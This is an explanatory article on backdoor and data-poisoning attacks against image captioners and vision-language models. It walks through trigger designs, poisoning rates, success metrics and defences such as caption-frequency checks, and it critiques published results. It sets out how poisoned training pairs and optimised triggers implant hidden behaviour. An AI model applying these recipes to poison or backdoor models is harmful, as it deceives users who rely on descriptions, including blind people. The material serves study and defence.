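# Backdoor attacks on image captioning models through poisoned training data

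## How captioning models learn from image-caption pairs, and what a backdoor is

An image captioning model is a neural network that takes an image and writes a sentence describing it. It learns to do this from thousands or millions of photographs that already have captions, so anyone who can tamper with those examples can change what the trained model does. Researchers call such tampering data poisoning. If an attacker puts the same small mark on some of the photographs and rewrites their captions, the trained model may acquire a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, here the mark. The model still describes ordinary photographs well, but when a photograph carries the mark, the model's caption contains the attacker's target text, which can be a single word or a full sentence.

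### From pixels to words

Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, treated captioning as a kind of translation, with an image in place of the foreign sentence. Their system has two parts. An image encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into words, one at a time. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. The chosen word becomes part of the input for the next step, and the process ends when the decoder produces a special stop word. For an image $I$ and a caption $S$ made of words $S_0, S_1, \dots$, the log-probability of the whole caption is a sum over its words:

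$$\log p(S\mid I)=\sum_{t}\log p(S_t\mid I,S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

Choosing the most probable word at every step can produce a poor sentence, so Vinyals and colleagues used beam search, keeping the 20 best partial sentences at each step. Each word's probability depends on the words before it, which also matters for an attacker who wants the model to output a fixed sentence. Once the model has produced the first few words of that sentence, the rest become more probable, so in principle the trigger only has to cause the opening words.

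In *Show and Tell* the image entered the decoder once, at the start, as a single vector. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, added attention. Their encoder supplies $L$ vectors $a_1,\dots,a_L$, each for a different part of the image. Before the decoder produces word $t$, a small network gives every part a score $e_{ti}$, computed from that part's vector and the decoder's current state. The scores become weights that sum to one, and the decoder receives the weighted average:

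$$\alpha_{ti}=\frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_{tk})},\qquad \hat z_t=\sum_i \alpha_{ti}\,a_i$$

The decoder's state changes with each word, and the weights change with it, so the part of the image that contains a dog can dominate the average when the decoder produces "dog". An attacker can use this link between a place in the picture and a word in the sentence to change one object's name and leave the rest of the caption alone.

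Newer captioners start from a large language model, a network already trained to continue text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these vision-language models into an image encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. The encoder commonly cuts the picture into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and produces a vector for each. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design in which the connecting mechanism is an adaptor, a comparatively small network that is trained while the encoder and language model stay frozen. BLIP-2's adaptor condenses the encoder's output, which can be 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, into 32 vectors of 768 numbers, less than a tenth as many numbers in total. A final layer converts these vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors, and they go in front of the text prompt.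 The language model then continues from this input as it would from any text.

The largest BLIP-2 model has 12.1 billion parameters, but only about 108 million of them, under one per cent, need training. Attackers therefore need less computation too. Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *TrojVLM*, implanted a backdoor by training only the adaptor, and the experiments in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) still do this for six attacks, with 3,000 training examples for each.

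### Why one training run teaches two behaviours

Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, until its captions for the training images come close to the captions people wrote. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, an attack they first presented at a conference in 2022, write the objective for $N$ image-caption pairs as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(I_i),S_i\big)$$

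Here $f_\theta$ is the captioner and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that measures how badly the captioner did on one pair. The usual loss is the negative of the log-probability in the previous formula. If the captioner gives the next word of the human caption a probability of one half, that word adds 0.69 to the loss, and if it gives a probability of one in a hundred, the word adds 4.6. Training software repeatedly computes the loss on a small batch of pairs and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it.

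Nothing in the formula separates true captions from false ones. Let an attacker tamper with a share $p$ of the pairs, putting the trigger on the images and the target text in the captions. The same objective then splits into two averages:

$$(1-p)\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+p\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{poisoned}}(\theta)$$

Without a trigger, the poisoned captions would conflict with the true ones. If the attacker replaced the captions of a random 30% of photographs with the target text and left the images unchanged, photographs of the same kind would have a true caption 70% of the time and the target text 30% of the time. The captioner would then minimize its loss by giving the target text a probability of about 30% on every image, and anyone using it would soon notice. A trigger removes this conflict by making the poisoned images different from the clean ones. The same parameters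 can then make the target text nearly certain for marked images and nearly impossible for the rest, which lowers the average loss on both groups. A large network has ample capacity for one extra rule, particularly one that holds without exception in the training data.

How strongly training pushes the model to learn the backdoor depends on the backdoor's share of the loss. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the poisoned pairs have a twentieth of the weight. When the attacker changes one word in a ten-word caption, nine of the ten terms in that pair's loss still train the model to describe the image accurately, and only one trains the backdoor. An attacker who runs the training can change these proportions. The loss that Lyu and colleagues use adds the average over clean pairs to the average over poisoned pairs. As written, this gives the two averages equal weight, however few poisoned pairs there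 are.

### Counting the poison

In the notation of Li and colleagues, $G$ is the operation that puts the trigger on an image and $S_t$ is the target caption. The poisoned set and the poisoning rate are then

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned}}=\{(G(I),S_t)\},\qquad p=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{poisoned}}|}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{attack}}|}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{attack}}$ is everything the captioner trains on, poisoned and clean together. For attacks that change only a word, $S_t$ differs from image to image: it is the original caption with the target text put in.

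The rate is less precise than it sounds, because most captioning datasets give each image several captions. Flickr8k, a collection of photographs that many of the attack papers use, has 6,000 training images with five captions each, or 30,000 pairs.

| Poisoning rate (share of images) | Images altered | Captions altered, all five per image | Captions altered, one per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,800 | 9,000 | 1,800 |
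| 5% | 300 | 1,500 | 300 |

Li and colleagues poisoned 30% of the images and replaced every caption of each one, which corresponds to the 9,000 pairs. Changing one caption per image in the same share of images would alter only 6% of the pairs and weaken the attack, because each triggered image would keep four true captions. Adding poisoned images instead of replacing existing ones also changes the rate, since 300 added images make up 4.8% of the resulting 6,300.

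### Measuring the backdoor

Two rates describe how the backdoor behaves after training. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images whose caption contains the target text. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered test images whose caption contains it anyway:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{N_{tc}}{N_p},\qquad \text{FTR}=\frac{N_{fc}}{N_b}$$

$N_p$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of triggered and untriggered test images, and $N_{tc}$ and $N_{fc}$ count the captions with the target text in each group. (The definition in Li and colleagues attributes $N_{fc}$ to the clean model, evidently a slip, since the rate tests whether the attacked model gives itself away.)

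Even a small false trigger rate can expose a backdoor. If one image in 10,000 carries the trigger and the model gives the attacker's text for 2% of the images without it, about 200 ordinary images will get that text for every one the attacker intended. Somebody would investigate if the text were a conspicuous sentence, but they might not if it were a common noun such as "cat". The false trigger rate is hard to interpret for a common noun, however, because many untriggered photographs do show cats.

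Papers also differ on what counts as a success. Li and colleagues accept captions identical or close to the target sentence. Lyu and colleagues require an exact match of the target text somewhere in the output. Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, aim to replace the name of a source object, which is in the image, with the name of a target object. They count any caption that contains the target object's name as a success. They test only on images with exactly one source object and no target object, because otherwise correct captions could count as successes. An ordinary captioner sometimes mistakes a dog for a cat, so the success rate of this kind of attack needs to be compared with the error rate on the same images without the trigger. For the same reason, a 90% success rate at changing a noun is not equivalent to a 90% success rate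 at producing a strange fixed sentence.

### Measuring the captions

Researchers measure clean performance, the quality of captions on untriggered images, by automatically comparing the model's captions with human ones. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) set out the standard formulas for this comparison in *Microsoft COCO Captions*. They also collected at least five human captions for each training image in COCO, a dataset of more than 330,000 images.

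BLEU-4 calculates the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the machine's caption that also appear in the human captions, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the caption is too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the machine's caption and a human one, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the length of each caption. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, and lowers the score when the matches are fragmented. *CIDEr* (2014) introduced a score of the same name that also compares word sequences but gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset, so "elephant" counts for much more than "a man".

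None of the four metrics uses the image. If the only human reference caption is "a dog runs across the wet grass" and the machine caption replaces "dog" with "cat", BLEU-4 is 0.64 and ROUGE-L is 0.86. When Chen and colleagues scored human captions against five other human captions of the same image, BLEU-4 was 0.217 across the test set. A caption that names the wrong animal can therefore score far higher than an accurate one that uses different words.

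Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, measured this weakness on pairs of captions that differ by one wrong word. CIDEr scored the true caption higher in 85.7% of cases, METEOR in 70.1%, BLEU-4 in 66.2% and ROUGE in 54.6%, where guessing would give 50%. RefCLIP-S, a newer score that uses the image as well as the human captions, reached 91.0%. A backdoored captioner could therefore misname objects slightly more often on clean images and still lose almost nothing in BLEU-4.

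Caption length also distorts the scores. When Sarto and colleagues let the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 write at its usual length, about 50 words, its CIDEr score fell from 69.6 to 0.3, though the scores based on image content barely changed. Experimenters get round this by asking for short captions. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* uses the captioning prompt "Describe this image in a short sentence."

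Absolute scores can't be compared across papers. For an unpoisoned captioner on Flickr8k, with attention and the same type of encoder, Li and colleagues report a BLEU-4 of 59.13 out of 100, while Fan and colleagues report 0.221 out of 1, or 22.1 out of 100. The two groups cannot have computed the score in the same way. The drop in score from the clean model to the attacked model within one paper is the informative measure.

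### What the attacker controls

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and controls, and captioning papers use three. The weakest attacker only supplies data. In the version Fan and colleagues adopt, the attacker does not know the training set or the model's exact structure, but can collect similar images and add a limited number of altered pairs to the set, up to 5% by default. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which studies a model that matches images with texts, also limits its attacker to injecting pairs.

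Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the training set but does not train the model. This attacker can choose which images to alter, replace all their captions and adjust the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that captioning models need a great deal of data, which developers get from third parties of unknown origin. That explains how poisoned pairs might enter the dataset, though a vendor who controls the entire dataset is rarer than a stranger who contributes to it.

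The strongest attacker runs the training and hands over a finished model. Lyu and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, which lets them add a term to the loss that keeps the rest of the caption sensible. An attacker who only supplies data could not change the loss.

The assumption about what the attacker controls determines which defences are possible. A victim who trains the captioner can search the training data for poisoned pairs, while one who downloads a finished model may have only the model to inspect. The assumption also limits what a result shows. If the attacker controlled the training loss, a successful attack is weak evidence that a few hundred bad pairs in somebody else's dataset would have worked.

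### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

Captioners are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a normally trained model gets them wrong. *CaptionFool* (2026) describes finding the alteration either by following the gradient, which means calculating which pixel changes raise the captioner's loss most, or by trial and error, for example with evolutionary algorithms. Neither method changes the training data. A backdoor attacker acts before or during training, and the weakness stays in the model's parameters until somebody removes it.

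Adversarial attacks, like backdoors, can control what a captioner writes. *CaptionFool* cites an attack that removes chosen words from captions, and Li and colleagues cite work that steers captioners to whole target sentences. Fan and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they say that adversarial attacks produce random errors whereas backdoors give control over the output. Reuse does not separate the two cleanly either, because some adversarial patterns work on many images. Fan and colleagues make their own trigger this way, by optimising a pattern against an object detector, a model that locates and names the things in a picture. The clearest test is to show the same marked image to a captioner of the same design trained on clean data, because if the false caption disappears, poisoning caused it.

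Backdoors also differ from targeted data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training data to change the output for one particular image. A backdoor works on any image that contains the trigger, including photographs taken after the captioner was trained.

### Who could be harmed

Blind people rely on image descriptions and are the least able to check them. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an application built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and followed them for two weeks. Its initial descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong. Participants still rated the application 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. They used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens, and its errors included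 wrong doses, like 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

These errors were accidental, but they suggest that a deliberate false detail could pass unnoticed among ordinary errors in a fluent description. In a study with 15 blind and low-vision people, *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) found that participants were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims when a prototype showed where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed. To help against a backdoor, the descriptions would have to come from different models, because a single backdoored captioner would tend to repeat the same falsehood whenever it was given the photograph containing the trigger.

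When software acts on a caption, no person checks whether the caption is plausible. *CaptionFool* lists social media platforms, search engines and self-driving cars among the systems that false captions could manipulate. Fan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a car whose captioner describes a stop sign with a trigger on it as a right-turn sign. In the main experiments, the captioners described dogs as cats and people as toothbrushes in photographs from standard research collections.

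## The first attacks, 2020–2022: one fixed caption for every triggered image

Lee, Kim and Ryou (2020), in *Poisoning Attack on Show and Tell Model and Defense Using Autoencoder*, poisoned a captioner two years before anyone reported measuring a backdoor in one. They had automatic safety checks at an electric factory in mind. They made small changes to the red, green and blue values of images to shift the features that a network extracts from them towards different targets, then used the altered images to poison the Show and Tell captioner. Their defence was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. The rebuilt image may lack tiny alterations because the code has little room for them.

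Their abstract describes no trigger and gives no poisoning rate or success rate. In 2022, Li and colleagues called their own attack the first backdoor attack on a neural captioner. That claim is compatible with the earlier work, because poisoned data can make a model worse in general, or wrong about certain things, without any trigger. Li and colleagues trained a captioner to produce one chosen sentence in response to a trigger, and measured its attack success and false trigger rates.

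### Noise over objects

Captions are mostly about objects, so Li and colleagues put their trigger where the objects are. They ran each image through YOLO-v3, an object detector that recognises 80 kinds of thing, including people, handbags and umbrellas. For every region in which it found an object, they drew a matrix $M$ of random numbers the size of the region and added it to the pixel values:

$$I_{\text{region}}\leftarrow I_{\text{region}}+\alpha M,\qquad M\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

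They set the strength $\alpha$ to 20, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Read literally, the formula changes about a third of the values in the region by more than 20 and one in twenty by more than 40, which could show as grain on a plain surface. The slides from Li and colleagues' conference talk show a different matrix, mostly zeros with a few entries of 1 or −1, which would leave most of the region unchanged. This matches Fan and colleagues' statement that the attack alters a fixed proportion of the pixels. It isn't clear which version produced the results, and one would be more visible than the other.

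Either way, the noise is random, so no two triggered images contain the same pattern. The captioner has to respond to a kind of texture because it can't memorise a particular mark.

Li and colleagues then replaced all five captions of each poisoned image with "you are under attack". They poisoned 30% of both the training and the validation images, and used the validation scores to decide when to stop training and which version of the captioner to keep. A version that has learned the backdoor scores better on the poisoned validation images because it produces their planted caption, so the victim is more likely to keep it. A victim who validated on separate, clean images would not give the attacker this advantage.

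The choice of sentence also makes the backdoor easy to learn. People seldom begin a description of a photograph with "you", so once the captioner has produced that word, the only continuation common in the training data is the attacker's. In effect, the captioner only has to separate noisy images from ordinary ones, and it has thousands of examples of each, so high success rates are unsurprising.

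Li and colleagues added noise to every test image in which the detector found an object, which was 971 of 1,000 images in Flickr8k and 982 of 1,000 in Flickr30k, a larger collection of the same type. They compared their trigger with that of BadNets, an early backdoor attack on image classifiers that puts the same white square on every image. The square was 15 pixels wide for Flickr8k and 18 for Flickr30k, on images 256 pixels wide, so it covered less than 0.5% of the image. The captioner was Show-Attend-and-Tell in all cases.

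| Training data | Flickr8k: success | Flickr8k: false triggers | Flickr8k: BLEU-4 | Flickr30k: success | Flickr30k: false triggers | Flickr30k: BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 59.13 | – | – | 64.42 |
| White square | 90.83% | 2.37% | 56.37 | 96.03% | 1.63% | 62.24 |
| Noise over objects | 94.64% | 4.94% | 56.72 | 97.56% | 2.44% | 63.23 |

Both triggers worked, and the noise worked slightly better. The noise succeeded on 919 of 971 images in Flickr8k, against 882 for the square, and on 958 of 982 in Flickr30k, against 943. Li and colleagues fixed the random seed and give one result for each attack, so we can't tell how much these numbers would change if they trained the captioner again, and the 15-image gap in Flickr30k could easily be chance.

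The noise also produced more false triggers. None of the four false trigger rates corresponds to a whole number of images out of 1,000, but all four do if the totals are 971 and 982, which suggests that Li and colleagues used the unmarked versions of the same test images. If so, the captioner trained on noise gave the caption "you are under attack" to 48 ordinary photographs in Flickr8k, and the one trained on the square gave it to 23. The noise therefore produced 37 more successes for the attacker, but also 25 more false triggers. This is probably because ordinary photographs can be grainy or contain rough textures, whereas few contain a clean white square of exactly the right size. Li and colleagues did not examine which photographs set off the backdoor by accident, so this explanation is a guess.

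The reported loss in caption quality is less than 1%. That holds for BLEU-1, which counts only single words and fell by 0.53 points on Flickr8k and 0.45 on Flickr30k. BLEU-4 fell by 2.41 and 1.19 points. False triggers probably account for only part of this. If the other captions average ten words, 48 four-word sentences that match nothing would lower BLEU-4 by about 1.4% of its value, or 0.8 points. A captioner can therefore produce a false "under attack" caption for one image in twenty and still score almost normally on the usual measure of caption quality, which is a good reason to report the false trigger rate separately.

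### Caption scores that are too high

A larger problem is that the BLEU-4 scores in the table are far higher than other researchers reported. The clean captioner scored 59.13 on Flickr8k, where Fan and colleagues got 22.1 with a similar model. Xu and colleagues, who designed Show-Attend-and-Tell, reported 19.5 and 21.3 for its two variants. On Flickr30k, Li and colleagues reported 64.42, while Xu and colleagues reported 19.1 and 19.9. The BLEU-1 scores also differ widely, at 87.36 for Li and colleagues and 67 for Xu and colleagues. Vinyals and colleagues put human performance on another dataset, Pascal, at a BLEU-1 of about 69.

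The published scores also allow a rough calculation of what the captions would have to look like. BLEU-4 is a geometric mean of four shares and BLEU-3 of the first three, so, leaving aside the penalty for short captions, the share of four-word sequences that also appear in the human captions is

$$p_4=\frac{(\text{BLEU-4})^4}{(\text{BLEU-3})^3}$$

with the scores written as fractions. For Xu and colleagues this gives between 5% and 7%. For Li and colleagues, whose BLEU-3 was 66.76, it gives 41%, and a penalty for short captions would make the true share higher still. No plausible improvement in the captioner would produce such a jump.

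Li and colleagues name the code they used for the captioner, so one possible explanation for the discrepancy can be checked. The code comes from *a PyTorch Tutorial to Image Captioning* (Vinodababu, 2018), which implements a version of Show-Attend-and-Tell. When it scores captions during training, it gives the captioner the correct previous word from a human caption at each step, whatever word the captioner actually produced. Reporting these scores as final results would understate the captioner's performance. On COCO validation images, Vinodababu's captioner had a BLEU-4 score of 24.29 with the human words supplied, 29.98 when it continued from its own words, and 33.17 with beam search. Each word predicted with help may be reasonable, but it follows the human caption rather than the captioner's own previous words, so the predicted words often fail to form the sequences that BLEU-4 rewards.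 This scoring method therefore does not explain the discrepancy. Nor does the newer encoder in this code, since even the best of these scores is far below 59, and it comes from a different dataset.

Two other mistakes could produce scores of this size. The code calculates BLEU with *BLEU Score*, by Lee, Li and colleagues, part of a standard language-processing toolkit that is designed to take each caption as a list of words. If it receives plain text instead, it compares the captions letter by letter, and any two English sentences share many letters. If the machine's caption is "a brown dog is running in a field" and the only human one is "a dog runs across the wet grass", two of the eight words match, for a BLEU-1 of 0.25, but 20 of the 33 characters match, counting spaces, for a score of 0.61. The other possible mistake is leaving in the filler markers that Vinodababu's code adds to short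 captions to make them all the same length. The code removes them before scoring, but if a modified version did not, every stretch of filler would count as a match. Both explanations are speculation, and nothing Li and colleagues published confirms either.

Even the drop of 2.41 points is hard to interpret until someone explains the scores, because their scale is unknown. If the scorer did compare letters instead of words, the drop in a word-based score could have been quite different. This problem doesn't affect the success and false trigger rates, which don't depend on BLEU.

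### A corner patch and a single word

Kwon and Lee published a simpler attack in August 2022, in *Toward Backdoor Attacks for Image Captioning Model in Deep Neural Networks*. According to Fan and colleagues, the attacker adds a trigger to the lower right corner of each image and changes the caption to one rare word. Kwon and Lee report an average success rate of 96.67% on COCO with a trigger size of 4%. If that means 4% of the image's area, a square trigger on an image 256 pixels wide would measure about 51 pixels on each side and be easy to see. Its area would be nearly twelve times that of the white square that Li and colleagues used on Flickr8k.

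This attack is even closer to image classification than the one by Li and colleagues, because the captioner only has to produce a one-word caption. In their abstract, Kwon and Lee describe success as the model misrecognising an image as a "target class", a term from image classification.

The paper also reports an average error rate of 9.65% on images without the trigger. The abstract doesn't define an error, although many different captions can be right for the same photograph. The figure might be the rate at which images without the trigger set off the backdoor, which would make the backdoor very conspicuous, or it might be the share of captions that fail some test of accuracy. Without an unpoisoned captioner's error rate on the same images, nobody can tell how much of the 9.65% came from the poisoning.

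### Thousands of identical captions

Li and colleagues tried to make their trigger inconspicuous in the image, but anyone who has the training data can detect the attack by reading the captions. After poisoning, "you are under attack" makes up 9,000 of the 30,000 captions in Flickr8k and 43,500 of the 145,000 in Flickr30k. A program that counts how often each caption occurs would rank this sentence first, and someone who read ten Flickr8k captions at random would have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

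The repeated caption would be noticeable even at a lower poisoning rate. If the attacker poisoned only 1% of the Flickr8k images, there would still be 300 copies of it, because each of the 60 images would have five identical captions instead of five different descriptions. The caption also has nothing to do with the photographs. In the conference slides, it appears repeatedly beside ordinary captions like "a little boys is enjoying a blue lollipop". Sorting the captions by length would also expose Kwon and Lee's poison, because it would group the one-word captions together.

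Once the victim has found the sentence, they can remove the poison simply by deleting every pair that contains it, without identifying the trigger. For Flickr8k, this removes 30% of the training data and leaves 4,200 images with 21,000 true captions.

The check would be less decisive in datasets with noisier captions. Vinyals and colleagues also trained on SBU, a set of a million Flickr photographs with descriptions their owners wrote when uploading them, and they warn that these descriptions are not guaranteed to say what the image shows. A caption unrelated to its image is therefore weaker evidence of tampering in SBU than in Flickr8k, where paid or recruited annotators described what they saw. Thousands of copies of the same strange sentence would still be worth investigating in either dataset.

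A victim who downloads a finished captioner has no training captions to count, but could still test it on ordinary photographs and look for a false trigger. At the false-trigger rate Li and colleagues measured for their noise on Flickr8k, 50 photographs would give a 92% chance of seeing "you are under attack" at least once. At the lower rate for the white square, the chance would be 70%.

Li and colleagues tested none of this, nor any other defence against their attack. The autoencoder that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2020 would have been an obvious candidate, since autoencoders tend to lose fine random noise when they rebuild an image. The evidence that the attack was stealthy consists of false trigger rates, BLEU scores and a few example pictures, none of which shows whether a victim would notice the repeated captions in the training data. Fan and colleagues gave this repetition as a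 reason to change only one object's name in each poisoned caption, which leaves the rest of the sentence true and different for every image.

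## Changing a single object name in the caption, 2024

Fan and colleagues published their attack in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2024. In their example, the attacker takes a photograph with the caption "A man sits on the chair", puts a faint mark on the man, and changes the caption to "A dog sits on the chair". Counting repeated captions would reveal nothing unusual in such data. After training, the captioner should call a marked man a dog and still name the chair correctly.

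This attacker only supplies data. The mark may cover at most 16 by 16 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, or 0.4% of the area, and may change each pixel value by at most 20 on the scale from 0 to 255. It is about the size of the white square that Li and colleagues tried on Flickr8k, but much fainter.

### Why older triggers failed

Fan and colleagues first tried to change a single object name with five existing triggers. Two came from the captioning attacks of Li and colleagues and of Kwon and Lee. The others came from attacks on image classifiers: the fixed patch of BadNets, the slight warping of WaNet, and the artificial reflections of Reflection Backdoor. In each case, Fan and colleagues put the trigger at the centre of the people in Flickr8k photographs, changed the word for the person to "dog", and poisoned 5% of the training data.

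| Trigger | Success | BLEU-4 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean training data) | – | 0.221 |
| BadNets patch | 0.65% | 0.065 |
| Kwon and Lee | 4.61% | 0.137 |
| Reflection | 5.19% | 0.189 |
| WaNet | 6.45% | 0.193 |
| Li and colleagues | 8.72% | 0.176 |

Li and colleagues' noise trigger produced the word "dog" for 8.72% of triggered images here, compared with 94.64% when it was used earlier to produce a fixed sentence on the same dataset.

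Fan and colleagues' explanation is that the captioner can't match the changed word to the right part of the image. A training example pairs an image with a sentence, but nothing in it connects particular pixels with particular words. The captioner's attention weights could supply the connection, but *Image captioning with weakly-supervised attention penalty* (2019) points out that captioners usually learn these weights only through the loss on the words, with no separate loss for attending to the wrong place. When "dog" appears in the caption of a man on a chair, the captioner could therefore link the word to the mark, the man, the chair or the wall behind him. Fan and colleagues give the example of a captioner that links "cat" to a cloud. It would mention cats whenever the sky is cloudy, with or without a trigger, which would make the attack fail and also spoil ordinary captions.

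Later results from a different type of model fit this explanation. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares backdoor attacks on two vision-language models, includes an attack that replaces one concept with another when the image contains a plain patch. With about 1% of the training examples poisoned, LLaVA-1.5 made the replacement in 17.1% of tests with the patch and 11.2% of tests without it, so it had learned to use the new word but had barely linked it to the patch. When 5% were poisoned and the same parts of the model were trained, the rates were 64.8% and 0.7%. A plain trigger can therefore work at this task if enough of the training examples are poisoned.

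The table is weaker evidence against the older triggers than it appears. Li and colleagues poisoned 30% of the images, six times the share in this comparison, and replaced whole captions. If an ordinary caption has ten words, "you are under attack" made up about 15% of all the caption words in their training data. Changing one word in 5% of the captions affects 0.5% of the words. Fan and colleagues did not test the older attacks with their original target captions at the lower rate, so some of the drop in success could come from having less poisoned data.

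The BLEU-4 score of 0.065 for BadNets is also suspicious. Changing one word in the middle of an otherwise perfect ten-word caption lowers BLEU-4 by about a third. Even a captioner that misnamed one object in every caption might score around 0.145, although the drop could be larger when few word sequences match to begin with. Li and colleagues poisoned far more data with a similar patch, and their captioner's score fell by less than 5%. A fall of 71% suggests that something else went wrong when Fan and colleagues trained this captioner. If so, its success rate is weak evidence about the patch.

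### A mark that already resembles the target

To strengthen the link between the mark and the new word, Fan and colleagues looked for a pattern that a neural network would already mistake for the target object. They calculated it with YOLOv5, an object detector. Let $\delta$ be the mark and $I\oplus\delta$ a photograph with the mark on the source object. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{I} L_{\text{adv}}\big(I\oplus\delta,\ c_{\text{target}}\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

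The loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the detector's usual training loss, computed with the wrong label. Its three parts measure whether the detector draws its box in the right place, whether it is confident that the box contains an object, and whether it gives the object the label $c_{\text{target}}$. Because only the label is false, the best mark leaves the detector's box around the dog but changes the label to "cat". The sum runs over many photographs, so a single pattern has to work on dogs of different sizes and colours. The constraint keeps the mark faint by limiting the change to every pixel value to less than $\epsilon$.

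The victim's captioner is a different network from the detector, so the mark only helps if it affects both. This is plausible, because networks trained on photographs tend to rely on similar features, and a pattern that causes errors in one often has some effect on another. The captioner has also learned from ordinary captions how to write about cats. If the mark makes the captioner's encoder produce slightly cat-like features where the dog is, the poisoned examples only have to strengthen an existing connection. On Flickr8k, marks made with different detectors worked about equally well, with success rates of 85.7% for YOLOv5, 85.9% for SSD and 87.4% for YOLOv8.

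This method limits targets to objects the detector can recognise. The usual public version of YOLOv5 recognises the 80 categories in COCO, which include stop signs but not right-turn signs. Fan and colleagues' example of the misread stop sign would therefore need a detector trained on other data.

Fan and colleagues never replaced the optimised pattern with a plain mark while keeping everything else the same, so it is uncertain how much the pattern contributes. The closest test is in *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier paper. Its attack makes vision-language models describe people as dogs by altering only the training images, not the captions. On COCO it succeeded 84.27% of the time with an optimised trigger, 78.40% with a plain patch and 74.16% with noise. The optimised trigger's lead of about 6 to 10 percentage points is far smaller than the gap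 between the older triggers (8.72%) and Fan and colleagues' own (85.7%).

In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a logo instead of an optimised pattern. With the logo in the lower right corner of the image, LLaVA called dogs cats in 98% of tests. However, the attackers controlled the training and trained every part of the model. When they froze the image encoder, success fell to 26%, presumably because the encoder could no longer learn to pick out the logo. An optimised pattern may therefore matter most to an attacker who can't be sure that the victim will retrain the encoder.

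### Placing the mark and keeping the original

Fan and colleagues put the mark at the centre of the detector's box around the source object. This is meant to change that object's features without changing those of its surroundings, so that the rest of the caption stays accurate. The mark's position also varies between photographs, which makes it harder to find than a patch that is always in the same corner. Fan and colleagues leave out photographs in which objects overlap heavily. If a person is holding a large doll, for instance, the centre of the person's box may fall on the doll, and the captioner would learn to associate the mark with the wrong object.

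Fan and colleagues also changed the training set by adding each poisoned example together with its clean original. Earlier attackers had added or substituted only poisoned examples. The captioner is trained on the same image of a dog on a lawn twice, once without the mark and with the word "dog" in the caption, and once with the mark and the word "cat".

The loss shows why this should help. Without the original, the captioner can learn to write "cat" for one particular photograph by memorising the lawn, and never use the mark. With the original in the training set, the lawn is equally common with both words. A captioner that ignores the mark has to treat the two copies as the same image and give "cat" the same probability $q$ for both, which leaves at most $1-q$ for "dog". Its average loss on that word is then at least

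$$-\tfrac12\log q-\tfrac12\log(1-q)\ \ge\ \log 2\approx 0.69$$

Without using the mark, the captioner minimizes its loss by giving each word a probability of one half. Only the mark differs between the copies, so the captioner must use it to reduce the loss further. Doing so can bring the loss on both copies close to zero.

Fan and colleagues report that adding the originals raised the attack success rate significantly on both Flickr8k and Flickr30k. Caption quality on clean images also improved in most cases, especially on Flickr30k. They attribute the better captions to the extra training data. The extra data also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because adding the originals gives the captioner additional accurate examples of the source object. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to add the same number of unrelated clean photographs instead. Clarke, Dubiński and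 colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, later found that matching clean examples can make poisoned data more effective in language models and a small image classifier, so the effect is not limited to captioners.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments also support the use of clean originals. Their training loss has one term for images with the trigger and another for the same images without it. When they dropped the term for clean images, the model made the swap in 100% of tests with the logo, but also in 90% of tests without it. With the two terms weighted equally, the rates were 98% and 1%. Unlike the optimised pattern and the central placement, the clean images were necessary for this attack.

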